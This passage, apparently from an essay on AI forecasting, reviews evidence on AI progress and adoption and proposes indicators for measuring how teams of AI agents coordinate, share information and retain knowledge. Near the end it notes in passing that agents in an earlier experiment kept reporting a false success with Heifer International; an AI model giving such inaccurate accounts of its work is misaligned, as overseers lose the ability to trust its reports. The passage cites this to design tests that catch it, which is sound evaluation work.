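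In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The furthest off were the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

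In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast was that the longest AI time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, already more than the long-run trend implied. By March, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. For instance, AI may design drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as something to work on, and ask how trials could become quicker.

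Todd's review is evidence against forecasts that AI progress will be slow, but most of it doesn't affect the argument about institutions. A model can solve 94% of FrontierMath without any hospital changing how it runs a trial. Only the review's revenue figures are relevant to that argument, because customers have to find a use for what they buy. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Adoption can therefore also be faster than expected, although sales don't measure how much customers gained.

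Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This effect is much larger than 30% more releases, and it occurred in a company that builds the tools and has strong reason to reorganise its work around them.

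AI looks less capable in ordinary work at such companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. Internal tasks also require knowledge of the company, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Internal tasks are therefore a harsher test of the model, but a more realistic test of how people and AI work together.

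Epoch AI also tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. More agents may not close this gap, since a team also needs a way to tell which of its results are good.

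### What a coordination indicator would report

A useful indicator of coordination would start with the gain from doubling the number of agents while total computing stays the same. If *S*(*N*, *B*) is the score of *N* agents that share a budget of *B* tokens, the gain is

*G* = *S*(2*N*, *B*) − *S*(*N*, *B*)

If one agent scores 40%, two score 46%, four score 50% and eight score 49%, successive doublings change the score by +6, +4 and −1 points, and the best team size for this budget is about four. Repeating the test with ten times the budget would show whether larger teams only needed more tokens. Time matters too, because a team that only matches one agent's score may finish days earlier. If doubling the team cuts the time for a job from 100 hours to 62, λ is about 0.69 for that step. Forecasting models lack this figure, and Trammell's proposed test with larger and larger groups would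 measure something close to it.

Percentages are hard to compare across benchmarks, but Epoch AI's curves could convert them to points on a common index. For example, suppose a model with an index of 174 scores 50% alone on a benchmark whose curve has a *k* of 0.1. If a team of its copies scores 66% with the same total budget, the team does as well as a single model with an index of about 180.6. Teamwork then adds 6.6 points, close to the gain Cunningham and colleagues expect from making algorithms 2.7 times as good. Forecasters could add this figure to the series they already use.

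The indicator should also measure how much a team's score drops when its information is split among its members. The same agents would do a task twice with equal budgets, first with all the documents available to everyone and then with a quarter of the documents each. If they score 80% and then 50%, the drop is 30 percentage points. For further comparison, one agent would do the task alone with all the documents. By Tran and Kiela's theorem, if the team beats this agent, the gap shows how much the agent's score suffers because it uses a long context badly.

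Long projects depend on what a team retains when its agents are replaced. To measure this, researchers could stop a team halfway and hand its files to new agents. They would compare the newcomers with a group that starts without the files and with the original team, which carries on:

share kept = (newcomers with files − newcomers without) / (original team − newcomers without)

If the scores are 48%, 30% and 60%, the newcomers keep 60% of the benefit, because 48 is 60% of the way from 30 to 60. Derex and colleagues made a similar comparison in their totem-pole experiment, where some people inherited someone else's recipes. For AI teams, the files should include some planted errors. Otherwise, a team could get full marks by preserving everything, including false claims like the success with Heifer International that the agents kept reporting.

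All of these figures depend on the tools as well as the model, so a published result would have to name both. Tests could keep the tools fixed for years to show how models improve, or let each company use its best tools to show what teams can do. METR faces the same choice with the software that runs its agents, and it picks whatever suits each model.

How much AI systems help people has to be measured separately, in hours of people's time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Comparing this speedup with Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6 when the models work alone would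 show whether people get the full benefit of the better model or hold it back.
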